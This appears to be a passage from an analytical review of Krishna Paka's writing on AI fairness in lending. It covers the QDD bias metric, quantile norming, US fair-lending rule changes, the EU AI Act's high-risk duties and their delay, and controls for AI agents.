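Only the ratio at $200,000 would have set off an alert. A conventional test can therefore depend heavily on the cut-off, but the comparison favors QDD. At $100,000, the difference between men and women had been under one point the day before, so anyone plotting it daily would have seen the jump. QDD also needs an alert level, which the authors leave users to choose. The experiment used a single bin, so it didn't test the comparison of people at matching ranks.

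### Changing the scores

FairCanary can also correct the gap it finds through quantile norming, which gives each member of the lower-scoring group the score of the person at the same rank in the other group. In the small example, B's scores of 0.72, 0.71, 0.40 and 0.30 become 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. B's third applicant now gets a loan at a pass mark of 0.55, and the two groups' approval rates are equal at any pass mark.

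Ghosh and colleagues consider norming justified only if bias exists, nothing else can reasonably explain the gap, and the bias affects everyone in the disadvantaged group equally. They tell developers to study the consequences first and suggest alternatives such as retraining the model. Paka's post omits these conditions and calls the feature "automatic bias mitigation". Even the salary experiment, where bias was certain, fails the third condition, because the fault hurt only women with postgraduate degrees. Norming would have raised the predicted salaries of other women too, so repairing the education records was the better remedy.

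### Would this work for lending?

The calculation requires the lender to know who belongs to which group. Paka made this point in the Bias Detector post, and Fiddler AI's tool let users upload protected attributes separately from the model's inputs. But US law generally bars lenders from collecting this information from applicants for anything other than a mortgage. Lenders and regulators therefore estimate it, often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with where they live.

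Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and the applicant's neighbourhood contains three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. The odds are 0.40 × 3 to 0.60 × 1, or two to one, so the method gives a 67 percent chance that the applicant is Black. An auditor can count this person as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. If the errors are unrelated to credit scores, counting people this way makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is. But neighbourhood is correlated with income, so the errors could make the gap look either smaller or larger. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the data already include group membership and do not address this problem.

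A gap in scores may also reflect a real difference in risk. Coots and colleagues studied a large American online lending platform whose automated model used neither race nor sex. They examined 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, estimating borrowers' race by the surname method and their sex from first names. They reasoned that if interest rates matched risk, loans to every group should be about equally profitable, and higher profits from one group would suggest the lender was overcharging it.

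Loans to Black borrowers and to men were less profitable than others. The researchers looked for the cause in the platform's risk estimates, but the platform kept its score secret, so they trained a substitute model on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and slightly overestimated how often women did. The platform's interest rates also suggested that it underestimated Black borrowers' risk, since they defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same rate. A second model that used the estimates of race and sex was accurate for every group. The table shows the returns and what the researchers predict would happen if the platform switched to such a model.

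| Borrowers | Annual return on loans | Change in approval rate | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | About +1 point | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | Little change |

The platform had also set higher target returns for Black borrowers on average, which means it already rated them as riskier. A QDD test on its scores would probably have shown a gap to their disadvantage. Quantile norming would then have raised their scores, even though the model was already underestimating their risk. Women's scores, by contrast, could match men's, giving a QDD of zero, while the lender still charged women too much for their risk.

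This evidence comes from a single platform and covers only people who received loans. Coots and colleagues point out that their test would miss a lender that unfairly refused some minority applicants and then treated the rest properly. They also checked whether the lender's attitude to risk or borrowers' shopping around for better offers explained the difference in profits, and neither did.

Ghosh and colleagues partly address the problem of real differences in risk. They chose a metric that a model cannot satisfy by reproducing biases in its data, so someone who thinks past discrimination caused the difference in repayment may still want to close the gap in scores. They also offer a conditional version of QDD, which a lender could use to compare only people with, for example, similar incomes and debts. They recommend using QDD alongside metrics based on actual outcomes, because without outcomes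 it can only approximate real discrimination. This is sensible advice for a lender, since QDD can give an early warning and repayment records can later show whether the scores were wrong.

Quantile norming creates a legal problem because it raises some applicants' scores but not others' based on race or sex. This is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Coots and colleagues say that even their more accurate model would be unlawful for this reason. A lender can more safely use QDD to find a faulty input and fix it for everyone.

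### Disparate impact in American law now

When Paka wrote these posts, Regulation B still supported testing for disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification. The regulation's wording on this "effects test" dated from 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the recent changes. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement.

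The CFPB issued its new rule on 22 April 2026. The rule removed the effects test and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. It took effect on 21 July, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The agency argued that the statute lacks the language about effects found in other anti-discrimination laws, and that the Federal Reserve had relied only on legislative history when it wrote the old regulation. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine notes that Supreme Court precedent still allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which matters for mortgages.

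The accounting firm KPMG points out that the ban on disparate treatment remains. The CFPB also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which exist to help disadvantaged borrowers. Lenders now probably face more risk from federal regulators if they adjust scores by race than if they leave a racial gap unexplained.

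The CFPB had already told Congress that spring that it was looking only for intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued to challenge the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

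States can still act under their own laws. On 10 July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts, according to the state Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants. According to National Law Review, it relied on its own consumer protection act as well as ECOA, and accused the company of not testing its models for discriminatory effects. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that the settlement also requires Earnest to maintain a detailed system for governing its models.

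Part of the case concerned "knockout rules" in Earnest's lending process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). These rules reject any applicant who fails a particular condition, whatever their score. A lender that used QDD to monitor only its scores would miss the rules' effect, so it would also need to compare final approval rates.

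## 2021 to 2026: the EU AI Act and the turn to AI agents

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, but most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring of individuals. Paka wrote about the Act soon after the proposal and again when it entered into force. The EU has since delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, and Paka has turned to AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps.

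### Paka on the 2021 proposal

In a post for Fiddler AI on 2 July 2021, Paka focused on the transparency, monitoring and record-keeping requirements for high-risk systems. As in his earlier articles, he argued that companies would need software to explain complex models and watch for drift. He gave the example of a recruitment model trained mostly on people with jobs, which would do worse after a recession, when more applicants were unemployed. Companies would also need to record predictions so they could replay and explain them later.

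Paka repeated his view that explanations should suit their audience, and he wanted rejected loan applicants to see suggestions for improving their chances. He added that detecting bias requires a separate process and tools. This was good advice because an explanation of one refusal can't show whether the lender refuses one group more often than another.

He had discussed the proposal a month earlier in *Model Performance Monitoring and Why You Need it Yesterday* (2021), an episode of the MLOps Community podcast that Fiddler sponsored. Paka said that human oversight goes beyond transparency, because people must be able to control a system as well as understand it. He compared this to a car whose controller slows it down when the sensor reads 27 miles an hour and the target is 25. For a model, the target might be an acceptable level of bias. If the model exceeded it, the team would retrain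 the model on data that better represented what it was now encountering. Retraining can help an outdated model, but it won't remove a bias that the new data also contain.

Paka also said on the podcast that SR 11-7 "mandates" explainability for deployed models, although the guidance never mentioned it. He had expected banks to be cautious about AI and was surprised to find them using deep learning and forming validation teams like those he had described in 2020. The speakers said that insurers, by contrast, had adopted less AI than expected, apparently because they lacked data.

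### The 2024 update

Paka and Karen He updated the post for Fiddler AI in August 2024. They kept the three requirements and much of the wording, including the recruitment example. They added the risks of language models, such as invented facts, leaks of personal data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

They acknowledged that explaining language models was "still an unsolved research problem". As partial substitutes, they suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, and scores that estimate whether an answer is faithful to its source material. Neither can replace feature attributions, which are calculated from the model itself. A chain of thought is more output from the same model and may not describe what produced the answer. A faithfulness score might show that a summary of a bank statement includes an invented payment,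 but not why the model recommended refusing the loan.

Paka and He dropped the advice about explaining refusals to applicants and about using separate tools to detect bias. They added "Human in the Loop" to the heading on monitoring but didn't describe how a person would intervene.

### Which financial systems are high-risk?

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, according to *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. *High risk AI in financial services*, by the law firm William Fry, adds that the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A tool that looks for forged payslips would probably qualify for the exception, but a credit score that also flags suspicious applications would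 not.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of what the Annex covers. A credit agency's score is high-risk even if another company makes the lending decision. Systems that only value collateral, monitor existing borrowers for signs of default or help applicants fill in a form are not high-risk, and neither are systems that handle health insurance claims. In 2019 Paka had used a denied loan and a denied insurance claim as parallel examples, but under the Commission's interpretation only the loan model is high-risk.

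The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. The table compares Paka's 2021 advice with the final duties.

| Subject | Paka's advice in 2021 | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | Mentioned the need for high-quality data | Data must meet quality criteria, and providers must look for harmful bias and correct it |
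| Logs (Article 12) | Record every prediction, or at least a sample | The system must automatically record events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Use explanation software | Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it properly |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Give people control as well as information | People must be able to oversee the system and override it |
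| Accuracy (Article 15) | Monitor for drift and set alerts | The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and providers must state how accurate it is |

Paka's advice on bias tools therefore matches a duty in the final Act, although Paka and He had dropped that advice by 2024. Paka was in one way stricter than the law on logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the minimum to record only for certain biometric systems, so a lender has some freedom to decide what its credit model logs. But Paka's fallback of recording a sample would be risky for a lender, because it could not explain a refusal it had not recorded.

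### Does the Act require explainable AI?

The Act does not require SHAP or any other explanation method. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output.

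A lender with a short scorecard could meet this standard by showing how many points each answer earns, but one with a complex model will probably need explanation software. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* treats explainability techniques as one of several engineering practices that can help providers comply. Paka went further in 2021, writing that enterprises "need to have Explainable AI solutions in place". A company can also meet the Act's requirement for an understandable system by building a simpler model.

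Article 13 protects deployers, such as the bank's staff, rather than applicants. Applicants have a separate right under Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out. SHAP values could help a lender identify those elements, but they wouldn't show the applicant whether the score was final or a loan officer could overrule it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

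Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, and the EU Court of Justice has found a similar one in the GDPR. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 will therefore probably have limited practical effect. It may matter most when a loan officer weighs a score alongside other factors, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not cover that case.

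### Existing bank rules and fines

The Act lets banks reuse some of the controls that financial regulation already requires. Under Article 17, a bank that follows EU rules on internal governance satisfies most of the duty to have a quality management system. It must still meet the Act's own requirements for managing risk, monitoring systems after launch and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 26, a bank that deploys a system can satisfy its monitoring duty through the same governance rules, and it can keep the logs with its other regulatory records. A European bank with a well-run model risk department therefore doesn't need a second one for the Act. Paka's posts don't mention these provisions, which reduce how much new software a bank needs to buy.

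Paka and He wrote that fines could reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover for serious violations, "such as using banned AI applications". That is accurate, but a lender would usually face a lower maximum. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, gives maximum fines of €35 million or 7 percent of turnover for using a banned system, and €15 million or 3 percent for breaching most other duties. Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* shows that the lower maximum applies to providers' duties for high-risk systems. The limit is normally the higher of the two amounts.

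For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for a faulty credit-scoring system would be €300 million rather than €700 million. For a lender with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent is €3 million, so the maximum would be the higher figure of €15 million. If that lender counts as a small mid-cap company, the maximum would be the lower figure of €3 million under a 2026 amendment.

### The delay to December 2027

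In 2024 Paka and He gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, which was then the correct date for credit scoring. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that the package would delay the rules for high-risk uses, including assessing loan applications, until December 2027.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) turned the proposal into law. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The main duties for Annex III systems, including credit scoring and life and health insurance, now begin on 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by EU product safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

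As of December 2026, a bank does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for its credit model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause, because it postpones only parts of the Act.

Some credit models may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a bank starts using a model before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply only once the bank significantly changes the model's design. The amendment doesn't say whether retraining the same design on new data counts as a significant change. This matters for lending because banks retrain their models to keep up with changes in borrowers and the economy. A bank might also put off a useful redesign to avoid the duties.

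The delay does not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter and kept its date of 2 August 2026. But applicants may have trouble using it at first, because the provisions that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 and the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act. A lender could cite either point to argue that it doesn't yet owe applicants an explanation under Article 86. Applicants' separate right under the GDPR is unaffected.

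### Sensitive data for bias tests

The Digital Omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. It already applies, so lenders can start testing before the main duties begin.

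A European bank that meets the conditions could therefore use actual records of ethnic origin, whereas American lenders often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. The bank must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must then restrict access, disguise people's identities, record why it needed the information and delete it once it has corrected the bias. These conditions don't apply to data on sex or age, which the GDPR does not class as special categories.

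Article 4a also bars the bank from giving other parties access to the sensitive data. This could affect companies like Fiddler, whose 2021 bias tool let customers upload protected attributes. A bank could comply more easily by running such software on its own servers than by sending the data to a vendor.

### From explanation to control

In July 2025 Paka wrote *A Practical Guide to Monitoring and Controlling Agentic Applications*, followed in August by *Enterprise AI Observability in the Age of Superintelligence*. Observability means being able to tell what a system is doing from the records it produces. Fiddler AI's index of posts on agents also lists his February 2026 piece on an "observability gap" in autonomous assistants such as OpenClaw. He gave a talk on agents that April.

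Paka and Krishna Gade, Fiddler's co-founder and chief executive, gave their reasons for this change on 27 January 2026 in Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Series C*, which also announced $30 million in new investment. They wrote that Fiddler began by explaining individual decisions, then added monitoring because a model's behaviour can change after launch. They argued that companies using agents also need to stop unwanted actions. A single request can lead an agent to search for documents, use several tools and models, and change stored data. Any of these steps can fail or return a plausible but wrong answer.

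Their solution is a "control plane", a layer of software that applies a company's rules to its agents while they run. It would record the steps behind each result, block forbidden actions and limit spending. It would also check the models that grade other models' work, since the graders can themselves be biased or inconsistent.

On the 2021 podcast, Paka had already argued for control as well as visibility. His example then was a model's bias across protected attributes, but in 2026 he and Gade wrote about controlling unsafe actions, data leaks and cost. They didn't mention lending, and their only reference to bias concerned the grading models. Fiddler still advertises its products for lending and insurance underwriting.

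Compliance remains central to the sales argument. Paka and Gade cited the EU AI Act's rules on logs and monitoring as evidence that regulators want "continuous oversight, not point-in-time documentation". The Act requires both, since under Article 11 providers must draw up technical documents showing that a high-risk system complies. A control plane could supply evidence for those documents, but it would not show that the training data were suitable.

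Blocking individual actions is also a poor way to prevent discrimination. A rule can stop an agent from sending a customer's file to the wrong person, because the mistake is visible in that one action. But unequal approval rates appear only across many decisions, each of which may look reasonable. A lender that uses agents would still need fairness metrics like those Paka promoted in 2021 and 2022.

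### Logs and explanations for agents

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so an agent that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk, whereas the American guidance SR 26-2 excludes agents. Whether the Act's high-risk duties apply also depends on the agent's exact task. In the Commission's examples about public benefits, a tool that only summarises medical reports for an official to review is exempt from these duties, but a chatbot whose advice influences the official's assessment is not. By the same logic, an agent that only summarised a loan file might be exempt, while one that recommended a decision would not be.

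Explanations made for scoring models cover only part of what an agent does. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's payslip, fetches a credit report, runs a scoring model and recommends a decision. If it misreads a monthly income of €4,200 as €2,400, SHAP may correctly show that low income reduced the score. The bank would then give the applicant a reason based on the wrong income. To find the mistake, the bank would need a record of how the agent read the payslip.

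Replaying an agent's decision is also harder. A bank can normally reproduce a credit score if it has kept the inputs and the version of the model. An agent may take different steps the second time, and the credit report may have changed. The bank has to save each document, tool result and model response as the agent works. To find out whether income mattered, the bank could run the case 100 times with the original income and 100 times with a higher one, then compare how often the agent recommends approval. This is slower and more expensive than testing a scoring model, and gives only an estimate.

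*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on logging, argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool use are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI. Failures often arise from unclear roles or weak oversight, which even a complete record of the software's actions can miss. For example, a log might show that a loan officer accepted an agent's recommendation but not whether the officer had read the file.

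Comparing final approval rates between groups carries over to agents most easily. The lender needs only each applicant's group and outcome, so the calculation is the same whether a person, a scoring model or an agent made the decision.
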